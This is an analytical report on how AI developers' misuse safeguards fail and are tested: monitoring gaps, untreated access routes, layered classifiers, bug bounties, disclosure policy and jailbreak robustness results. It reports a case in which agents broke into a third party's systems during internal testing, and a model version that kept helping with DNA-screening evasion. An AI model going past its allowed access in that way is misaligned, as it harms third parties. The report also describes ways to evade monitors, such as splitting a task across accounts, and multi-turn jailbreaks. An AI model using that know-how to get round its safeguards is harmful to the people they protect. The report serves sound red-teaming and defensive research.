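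Account monitoring can also fail when someone uses several accounts, or models from several companies, because no single developer then holds the whole record. No labelling can fix this. However, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* observes that an agent working through a divided task typically does something harmful in its own right, such as accessing credentials, several requests before the final harm. A monitor may therefore be able to intervene before it can infer the whole plan.

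### The wrong person is trusted

Developers also look for evidence about who the user is, the weakest being what the user claims in conversation. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 accepts authorisation claims it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. On Fable, the classifiers should still block the work that follows, as long as they don't give the claim as much weight as the model does.

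Vetting gives better evidence, but a mistake in vetting does more harm because vetted users get looser safeguards. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised accounts and trusted users who go beyond their approved work. With Daybreak Blue access, Astra's completion rate on cyber red-teaming tasks rises from 7.4% to 76.9%, so an impostor with that access would not need a bypass for most such tasks.

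Some safeguards still apply to users with vetted access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses some requests under Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, vetted users are still monitored and still denied the most dangerous kinds of help. On a test of advanced cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. These safeguards therefore limit what an impostor could gain from vetted access, but mostly outside the work the programme is meant to allow.

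OpenAI also tries to make trusted accounts harder to steal by giving individual members only standard access unless they switch on extra account security. But account security doesn't help if the developer got the user's identity wrong in the first place, and some facts about users are hard to check. In June 2026, a US order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

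### A route lacks the full set of safeguards

A company may offer the same model through a chat application, a coding tool and several programming interfaces, and also use it internally. Each route needs its own connection to the classifiers and monitors. If a route isn't connected, its users have no classifiers or monitors to bypass.

Anthropic found such a gap in its own operations. It introduced blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run them on its contractors' traffic until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to it. Anthropic reviewed the traffic and found no clearly concerning misuse, but still concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps it does not know about. That seems right, because even excellent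 classifiers would have made no difference to the contractors' conversations during those eleven months.

Internal testing can leave a similar gap. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a third party's systems while working in a setting that OpenAI's production safeguards did not cover. Later tests led OpenAI to believe that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the intrusion.

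Other differences between routes are deliberate. OpenAI does not apply its monitor for misbehaving agents to Astra in one of its programming interfaces, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Exemptions for trusted users are also deliberate, and Anthropic listed them in its May 2025 safeguards plan among the ways around its classifiers, along with theft of the model's weights.

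Trained refusals are the natural backstop because they are part of the model wherever it is used. But their strength varies, since Fable 5.1 handles harmful requests better with the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. Later review can uncover misuse that got past the other layers, if the company keeps records for the access route involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that review finds some misuse, but not what share it misses.

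### Why independent layers help

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either one can stop a request on its own. If their mistakes are independent, the second layer misses 10% of what the first one missed, so together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same requests, together they still miss 10%.

Real layers probably fall somewhere between being independent and missing all the same requests. Suppose two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and 40 of those requests get past both. The pair then misses 4%, four times the rate for independent layers. A developer who tested each layer separately would see only the 10% miss rates and might wrongly expect the pair to miss 1%, so developers have to test the layers together.

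In a cascade, the system blocks a request only if both checks catch it. If each check independently misses 10% of harmful requests, the cascade catches 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% and misses 19%, which is worse than either check alone. The first check therefore has to flag broadly, and layers outside the cascade, such as trained refusals, still matter.

Layers are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different information or training. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and its after-the-fact safeguards to "decorrelate" them. Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a classifier serves the same purpose. Some overlap in the layers' mistakes is probably unavoidable. A probe reads the activations of the same model whose refusals it backs up, so a request that the model processes as harmless could get past both the probe and the refusals.

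Training layers separately cannot remove a blind spot that comes from the policy itself. If the policy permits a request, every layer that follows it will probably let the request through, however differently the developer built them. Layers that each check one conversation at a time are also likely to miss harm spread across ten. Catching harmful combinations of permitted requests therefore requires a layer with different information, such as an account's history, more than another classifier of the same kind. Average results also overstate how well a layered system resists attack, because attackers do not choose requests at random. Someone who finds a shared blind spot can keep using it until the developer closes it.

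### Why hosted safeguards do not carry over to downloadable weights

All of this assumes that the developer hosts the model and every request passes through its servers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run. Classifiers, access controls and account monitoring are separate from the weights, so whoever runs a copy decides whether to use them. The developer could publish a probe or classifier with the model, but could not make anyone use it.

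When a developer releases a model's weights, the safety training is the only safeguard included in them, and anyone with a copy can train the model further to weaken its refusals. The developer cannot see how people use the copy, suspend an account or force an update when someone finds a weakness. Stolen weights create the same problem, so every other safeguard on a restricted model depends on keeping its weights secure.

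## Who looks for bypasses, and under what rules?

Developers often learn that a safeguard rests on a false assumption only when someone bypasses it and tells them. The people who look for bypasses range from the developer's own staff to strangers using the public product. They differ in how much they can see, why they look and what they are allowed to say afterwards.

| Group | Typical access | Why they look | Main limit |
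|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | The model and every safeguard, before and after release | To fix weaknesses before attackers find them | They may share the designers' assumptions |
| Contracted testers | Whatever the developer grants | Payment and reputation | The client sets the scope and judges the results |
| Government institutes | Early access by agreement | Public safety and national security | Britain's institute cannot demand access or stop a release |
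| Bounty hunters | A test version or the public product | Rewards and recognition | They earn nothing for bypasses outside the rules |
| Independent researchers | Usually the public product | Curiosity, reputation, a wish to warn people | They cannot see which safeguard failed |
| Rival companies | The public product, or access as a partner | Their own security, research, commercial advantage | Conflicts of interest |

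### Developers' own teams and the firms they hire

A developer's own testers have the most access to the system. They can switch off one layer at a time, see the score a classifier gives an attack, and start before the product is on sale. They can also automate the work. Anthropic, for example, used automated red-teaming systems to produce training material for Fable's classifiers. An automated attacker can make far more attempts than a person and repeat them all on the next version of the model. But something has to judge which attempts succeeded, and its mistakes carry over into the results.

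Testers outside the AI companies can also automate the search for bypasses. In February 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In-house testers may overlook the same things as the colleagues who built the safeguards, and a serious finding late in testing could delay a product that their employer wants to sell. Outside firms help with the first problem. OpenAI works with expert red-teaming organisations that try to get past all of its defences, as a determined, well-resourced attacker would.

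Hiring an outside firm does less to reduce the conflict of interest, because the developer still chooses and pays the firm. The developer may also decide what counts as a success in a test of its own product. Anthropic did this when it ruled that ten of Trajectory Labs' 11 candidate breaks consisted of permitted requests, though that ruling may well be right.

### Government institutes

AISI tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023, and by May 2026 it had roughly 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four staff members trying to get a chatbot to help with a biological weapon, using their own questions and custom software. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said AISI shares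 its results with the model's developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Few other outsiders have such a regular exchange with developers.

AISI also gets early access to some models. It was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models. It calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could presumably stop cooperating.

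People move between the institute and the industry it examines. Some of its staff used to work at OpenAI or Google. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Pay makes recruitment hard. Staff below senior level earn at most £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join.

The American equivalent of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI has £360 million, or about $480 million, in backing. AISI's figure appears to cover several years and CAISI's only one, so the gap is smaller than it looks, though still large. Governments may also start to get early access to models more routinely. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic promised in July to give designated government partners expanded early access to future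 models that materially advance capabilities.

### Rivals and independent researchers

Rival companies have the skilled staff and computing power to find bypasses, and they often depend on each other's products. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, found the weakness that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026. A rival might gain from a competitor's embarrassment, but it also has a reason to be discreet, because the same technique might work on its own models. The best way to handle a rival's report is to repeat the test, as Anthropic did with Amazon's findings, on other companies' models as well as its own.

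Independent researchers have no client to please and can choose their own targets. Some also examine other people's findings. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, looked at Amazon's bypass and found it easy, but argued that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Her assessment was useful because the finder and the developer both had a stake in how serious the bypass seemed.

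Researchers who test safeguards from ordinary accounts see only the product's outputs. When they get a surprising answer, they may not know whether a classifier failed, whether the developer's policy allowed the request, or whether the answer would help an attacker. They also risk losing their accounts, because they send much the same requests as people trying to misuse the model, and the developer's monitoring has little basis for telling the two groups apart.

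### What the bounties pay for

A bug bounty tries to bring such people into an agreed process by paying them for what they report. AI companies took the practice from software security and at first left jailbreaks out. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported that OpenAI's original bounty offered up to $20,000 for security flaws but excluded model safety issues because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, gave a related reason in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), saying it was broadly recognized that every deployed model could be jailbroken to some extent. Paying for every jailbreak would therefore mean paying for reports of a weakness that companies already knew about.

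In 2024 Anthropic limited its bounties to the jailbreaks it feared most, offering up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in critical, high-risk domains. It let participants attack a safety system it had not yet released. Later programmes also focused on universal jailbreaks and offered larger rewards.

| Programme | In scope | Top reward | Entry and confidentiality |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic challenge, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers for weapons-related content | $25,000 | By invitation |
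| Anthropic's standing bounty | Universal jailbreaks that yield detailed help with biological threats | $35,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's HackerOne programme, July 2026 | Possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | None announced | Open to security researchers; no confidentiality terms announced |
| OpenAI's biology bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | $50,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement |

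The May 2025 challenge ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company kept the challenge invite-only to give participants timely feedback. Four days after the challenge closed, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

In the standing bounty, accepted participants receive a set of harmful biology questions and free use of a test version with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced live model. Payment depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, which Anthropic alone judges, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. People outside the programme can submit universal jailbreaks for biological threats through the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. Anthropic also accepts reports of such jailbreaks found on social media.

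Cybersecurity followed in July 2026, when Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale and invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. The scope is harder to define than in biology, because a reported bypass may turn out to be security work that Anthropic permits.

OpenAI's biology bounties began as time-limited contests to get a model to answer every question on a set list. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten questions with one prompt, in a fresh conversation and without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and accepted attacks only on the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this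 into a permanent private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models and doubled the reward to $50,000.

A strict pass mark makes claims easy to check, but it excludes some bypasses that matter. A technique that unlocks one crucial step toward a weapon would fail the test, even though OpenAI tracks such bypasses as serious. A technique that works only in a product that the rules don't cover might also fail. OpenAI can make smaller awards for partial successes, but researchers cannot count on getting them.

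The rewards are also modest for the effort. At OpenAI's $50,000 rate, the prize for the single universal jailbreak found in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 would have come to about $13.50 for each of the estimated 3,700 hours that participants spent in total. The two companies' tests differ and an expert would be faster, but most entrants should expect to earn nothing. Such prizes probably appeal most to people who already have a promising technique or would enjoy the attempt anyway.

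OpenAI's much larger rewards of November 2026 cover vulnerabilities in the company's software rather than biology jailbreaks, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. A universal biology jailbreak therefore pays more than most critical software flaws but less than the most highly rewarded ones. Typical payments are far smaller than any of these. In March, before the increase, DIGIT put the average payout in OpenAI's security programme at $590.95 over the previous three months.

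That same month OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. These include ways for an attacker's text to hijack somebody else's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time, and ways for users to get around account bans. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to private campaigns on particular harms. None of these programmes offers a set reward for a cybersecurity jailbreak of an OpenAI model. This is surprising, because OpenAI rates its strongest model Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology. However, contracted testers do some of the same testing.

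### Legal protection

Someone who attacks a company's safeguards without permission may break its terms of use, and in some countries may also face a claim under computer-misuse law. Security programmes often address this with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

Anthropic made such a promise in the May 2026 policy for its security bounty. The promise covers people who, in Anthropic's sole judgment, make a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy. They must avoid causing harm, exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and keep none of the data they find. They may not refuse to disclose a flaw unless paid, or threaten to release one irresponsibly. In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to protect the researcher's name.

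The same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope and gives researchers a separate email address for them, so it is unclear whether the safe harbour protects someone who tests Fable's classifiers on their own initiative and writes to that address. Participants in the standing biology bounty are in a better position because Anthropic has given them a test version and permission to attack it. OpenAI's July announcement mentions a non-disclosure agreement but no safe harbour, though the terms that participants sign may include one.

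Even a clear safe harbour has limits. Anthropic promised not to take legal action, but it did not promise to leave a researcher's account open, and a company's promise cannot bind a prosecutor or another business. This matters more for cyber jailbreaks than for biology ones, because a researcher might be tempted to prove a bypass by having the model break into a real system, whose owner could rightly complain. A cyber bounty therefore needs practice targets as well as legal wording.

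### The argument over publication

Anthropic has very different disclosure rules for software vulnerabilities and for jailbreaks found in its biology bounty. In its security policy, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish the software vulnerabilities they discover, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation and agree the timing. Participants in the biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even a resolved one, or any details of the classifiers.

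One argument for publishing bypasses is that it puts pressure on companies. A company that knows a report will become public has a reason to act quickly, and customers can judge a product by its record as well as its advertising. Publication also lets other researchers check whether the fix works. Outsiders can try the technique themselves, which corrects exaggerated claims by both critics and companies.

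However, an attacker can use a working universal jailbreak for biology as soon as it becomes public. A public warning also helps less than it does with ordinary software flaws, because the people a biological weapon might harm can't protect themselves by installing an update. Secrecy gives the developer time to retrain its classifiers. Retraining may block one form of a technique but miss a closely related one, so a developer can argue that even an old method should stay private.

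If no fix is ever complete, that last argument would let a company keep every finding secret forever, including those that would embarrass it. Secrecy also protects the public only until somebody else finds the same weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance each month that a malicious person discovers it independently. The chance of that happening within six months is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Any steady risk of rediscovery makes a delay worth less the longer it lasts, and a developer that makes no progress on a fix in that time gains little from secrecy.

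Strict confidentiality can also slow repairs at other companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people to report a vulnerability that affects several AI services to each organisation, and in its security bounty the company promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws elsewhere. But the biology bounty's terms, read literally, would require a participant to get Anthropic's consent before telling OpenAI that the same jailbreak worked on its model. Anthropic might readily agree, but it would be better to write that permission into the rules, since a technique that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's.

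Researchers can also publish part of a finding. AISI releases some of its research and shares much of the rest only with certain government agencies and companies. The New York Times, which first published the account of AISI's red team, agreed not to name the chatbot involved. Readers learned that a real product's safeguards had failed, but not how to repeat the bypass. They also could not avoid the product or ask its maker for an explanation, so the article put little pressure on any particular company.

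### How far the software model fits

In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software, a researcher reports a flaw privately and the company confirms it. They agree on a deadline, often about 90 days away, and the researcher publishes once users have had a chance to update or the deadline has passed. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered how much of this could work for AI safeguards.

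Much of the procedure for disclosing software vulnerabilities is easy to apply to AI models. A developer can offer one address for reports, reply within a fixed time, credit the finder and promise not to sue. It can also patch bypasses faster than many software companies can patch vulnerabilities, because it runs the model on its own servers and does not have to wait for customers to install an update.

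It is hard to tell when a flaw in a classifier is gone. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and show that the old attack no longer works, but a classifier has no such line, and retraining changes its decisions in ways that nobody can fully check. OpenAI's original objection that these are not discrete bugs still applies. Findings are also harder to reproduce, since a model can give different answers to the same request, so a sensible report would include the number of attempts and how many succeeded.

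A bypass with no complete fix can still have a disclosure deadline, but what is published at that point should change. A software researcher would normally publish the technical details. For a dangerous bypass, the finder and the developer could instead publish the date of the report, the models affected, the type of safeguard that failed, and how often the attack worked before and after the change. Customers and other researchers could then hold the developer to account without receiving the attack itself. There is much less reason to hold back the details of a minor bypass that gives an attacker no real help.

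Reporting a bypass privately before publishing it works least well for models with downloadable weights, because their developers cannot repair copies already in use. If the bypass also works on hosted models, the companies that run them need to hear about it before the public does.

### The withheld claim of July 2026

Pliny the Liberator, a prominent pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing techniques openly, claimed in July 2026 to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to release it. The decision suggests that some people outside the companies also see a case for secrecy.

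No developer or independent tester appears to have publicly confirmed the claim, and no developer seems to have announced a fix. The claim could still be true, since a developer might have received the technique privately and kept quiet, and a non-disclosure agreement could have prevented Pliny from saying so. But without seeing the technique or a test of it, outsiders cannot know how many kinds of request it unblocked, how reliably it worked, or whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

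Even a public demonstration can be disputed. A month earlier, Pliny had claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the technique did not bypass its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026). When a technique is withheld, outsiders have even less evidence and must rely on the reputation of the finder or the company, both of which have a stake in whether the claim is believed.

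A trusted third party could verify or refute a claimed bypass without publishing the attack. AISI, for example, could run the technique against a private set of questions, tell the affected companies, and announce only which models failed and how badly. Much of the method already exists, because the bounty programmes use private question sets and agreed standards for success. The finder would have to trust the tester with a working attack, and the companies would have to let the tester announce the result.

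## How hard are current models to bypass?

Outside testers have reached different conclusions about the safeguards of current models. AISI, the British government institute, has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tried 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 and found none that worked reliably. In the same month, researchers at Cisco, the networking company, reportedly got information about biological weapons from three leading chatbots within five turns. These results can all be true, because the systems, the attacks and the definitions of success differed.

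### AISI still breaks every model, but it takes longer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced systems since late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red team, Davies said the team looks for universal jailbreaks that give accurate help throughout a harmful project, and that it has broken every model it has tried.

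The same work shows that some safeguards are improving. AISI's experts took about 10 minutes to break one model and just over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to break another released six months later. They broke the first with a public attack they already knew, so part of the gap may come from having to invent an attack rather than reuse one. The second model is still an improvement, because an attacker who can only copy public techniques would have broken the first and might well have failed on the second.

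Davies calls time a rough measure of difficulty. AISI's red team has practised for two years and writes its own software, so a beginner would probably need much longer or give up. But seven hours was the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, and anyone who is given one can use it immediately, until the developer blocks it.

The improvement is also narrow. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. A developer can therefore publish strong results for biology while users post offensive answers from the same model online. The time needed also varied between developers, from about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models to about five hours for others.

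Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate work on safeguards, such as adding classifiers, and little of it to models becoming more intelligent. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks somewhat better, but the trend was much too weak to explain a 40-fold rise. If Davies is right, developers can't expect a smarter model to be much harder to bypass unless they also work on its safeguards. Davies also expects attackers to keep improving and thinks developers are a long way from stopping determined attackers.

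### The same attacks on four models

AISI did not name the models in these comparisons, but a comparison by FAR.AI does name its models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers used the companies' own APIs, so each company could run its usual safeguards around its model.

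The researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. Every attack was a script that did not change in response to the model's answers.

The researchers then tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests were technical ones that outside specialists had reviewed, and the other half made their harmful purpose plain. Running every attack on every request would have taken more than two million exchanges across the four models, so the researchers screened the attacks in three stages. Within a domain, an attack had to succeed on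 at least 4 of 8 requests, then 12 of 24, and finally 54 of 72 (75%). They called an attack universal if it passed the last stage in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
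| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Gemini, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. On Grok, the shares were 6.3% and 77%. But the expert did not find new kinds of weakness. The expert's attacks succeeded most often on largely the same combinations of model and domain as the random attacks did.

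The results in biology differ from the headline totals. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a $58 attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. That may be true of individual answers, but $58 is the estimated cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The cheapest domain was cybersecurity, at $24.

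Outside biology, Grok 4.5 was no more robust than its predecessor, and random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall. The search found none for two older models from the other companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This supports Davies's view that robustness depends on investment. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

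FAR.AI's main worry is that an attacker refused by one model can try another. How much this matters depends on whether the less protected model is equally helpful, which the researchers did not measure. They checked that answers were detailed and relevant, but not that they were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. They therefore do not think developers can rely on the effect for protection.

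### What a result of zero shows

FAR.AI's zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol limit how common working attacks can be, but they do not show that none exist. Suppose that a share *p* of the attacks in FAR.AI's collection would work on Fable. One random attack fails with probability 1 − *p*, and 1,000 independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which so many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

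(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

The test therefore puts the success rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives approximately this limit. Timm and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula for their intervals, which would put the limit at about 0.38%.

If only 0.3% of 100 million possible attacks worked, that would still be 300,000 working attacks. The test could also easily have missed rarer successes. If one attack in 1,000 worked, a random sample of 1,000 would include no working attacks about 37% of the time.

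The same shortcut gives a limit of 0.6% for the 500 expert-designed attacks, but that figure means less because the formula assumes a random sample. One person chose these attacks deliberately, and another expert might think of better ones.

The limit also applies only to the kind of attack that FAR.AI tried. FAR.AI left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack according to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. It acknowledges that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026 is one such method. FAR.AI also tested only chat, without tools or long tasks, although Anthropic regards long tasks as the route to widespread cyber abuse.

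Grading errors make the zeros even weaker evidence. Three automated graders judged whether each answer was helpful, relevant and detailed enough. On 600 answers that FAR.AI's staff had labelled by hand, the graders counted only 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they missed successes at the same rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% mark. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to pass.

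In biology, the graders missed 33% of real successes, so an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average. Some attacks on Grok 4.3 still passed in biology, so the graders' miss rate must vary between attacks. Even so, a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in cybersecurity, where the graders missed 11.4% of real successes.

Timm and colleagues first tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with medium reasoning, and planned to retest any promising attacks at a high setting. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the zeros are stronger evidence of resistance than they would be if the models had been tested at the high setting.

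The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because FAR.AI found no jailbreak whose cost it could measure. More failed attempts would have raised the limit. The figure also assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. It is useful for comparing the four models, but it is not the price of buying a bypass of Fable.

### Outside attacks on Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, after three outside firms had attacked its cyber safeguards. Anthropic published these results:

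| Firm | What it tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, aimed at reproducing exploits for known flaws | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable alone |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that could be turned into a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 pieces of flawed code | No working exploit |
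| Gray Swan | The same attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

These tests suggest that getting a complete attack out of Fable 5.1 is difficult, but the samples are small. Gray Swan's attacker failed on all 100 harmful questions, which by the same shortcut puts the success rate below about 3% for questions and attacks of that kind. The limit from FAR.AI's 1,000 attempts is ten times lower, but Gray Swan's attacker had been trained on real attack techniques and was probably more skilful than a random script.

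Trajectory Labs' result depends on what counts as a bypass. Of the ten candidate breaks that Anthropic attributed to permitted requests, six produced no working exploit. The other four produced one only because the testers also used a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve comparable results without Fable's help. Having similar testers attempt the same tasks with the weaker model alone would test this prediction.

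Anthropic also ran an automated test in which a language model without safeguards stands in for a human red-teamer and gets 400 calls to the protected model. It is told when the safeguards block it, and it can go back to an earlier point and try something else. Each task has a goal that a program can check, such as encrypting a victim's files, so a plausible but useless answer does not count as success. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

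Equal robustness is only partly reassuring, because the underlying model had improved. Without its safeguards, it produced working exploits in 98% of trials on a test involving flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 88.4% for its predecessor. If equally strong safeguards protect a more capable model, a successful bypass is more useful to an attacker.

Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level of its severity scale for either model, but it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. In a separate test, the classifiers on Fable 5.1 got the maximum score for flagging examples of harmful cyber activity. That test measures how many kinds of harmful activity the classifiers recognise, not how well they resist attempts to disguise that activity.

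All these tests concern cybersecurity. For biology, Anthropic kept the safeguards it had used on Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November and calls its safeguards equally robust. If so, the September results are a reasonable guide to the current model too. But the new safeguards block far fewer requests, so somebody should repeat the attacks.

### OpenAI's models with and without classifiers

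OpenAI reported that in its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore failed to refuse 8.5%, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. These rates cover only part of the safeguards, because they leave out the classifiers.

A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, since variations on the same idea may all fail or all work. But the calculation shows why OpenAI adds classifiers and acts against accounts that keep trying.

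GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much a model's refusals can differ from the robustness of the whole product. Sol failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's test requests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it attacked the model through OpenAI's public interface. OpenAI and FAR.AI used different attacks, so their results are only loosely comparable, but the most likely explanation is that the outer safeguards stopped many attacks that the model alone would have let through.

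SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, compared the safeguard layers directly on a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the model and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and in the preceding weeks had given SecureBio several versions with different safeguards. One SecureBio test measures whether an AI agent can get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. A version with no biology safeguards scored 69.8%, so the model had a real ability that the safeguards needed to block.

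SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these refusal rates:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
|---|---:|
| No biology safeguards | 0% |
| Early version, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, classifiers off | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio had tested without classifiers, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every request. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had therefore almost completely lost this safeguard. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warned that this help might still work with the dangerous sequence.

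SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. Users of the public product would not have noticed it, because the classifiers blocked every request throughout. But an attacker who got past the classifiers, or a trusted user for whom OpenAI had switched them off, would have met almost no resistance from the early version. Developers therefore need to test each layer separately as well as the whole system.

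SecureBio measured whether GPT-6.2 Astra and its classifiers refused a set of requests, and did not report searching for bypasses. The 100% figures therefore do not show that the model is hard to bypass, because a system can refuse every plain request and still fail against a skilled attacker.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

Many safety tests send a model one prompt and grade one answer, but real attackers can respond to a refusal and try again. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, tested 15 models from five companies both ways, with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks spread over several turns, in which the attacker could adapt.

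| Model | Successful attacks, single prompt | Successful attacks, several turns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
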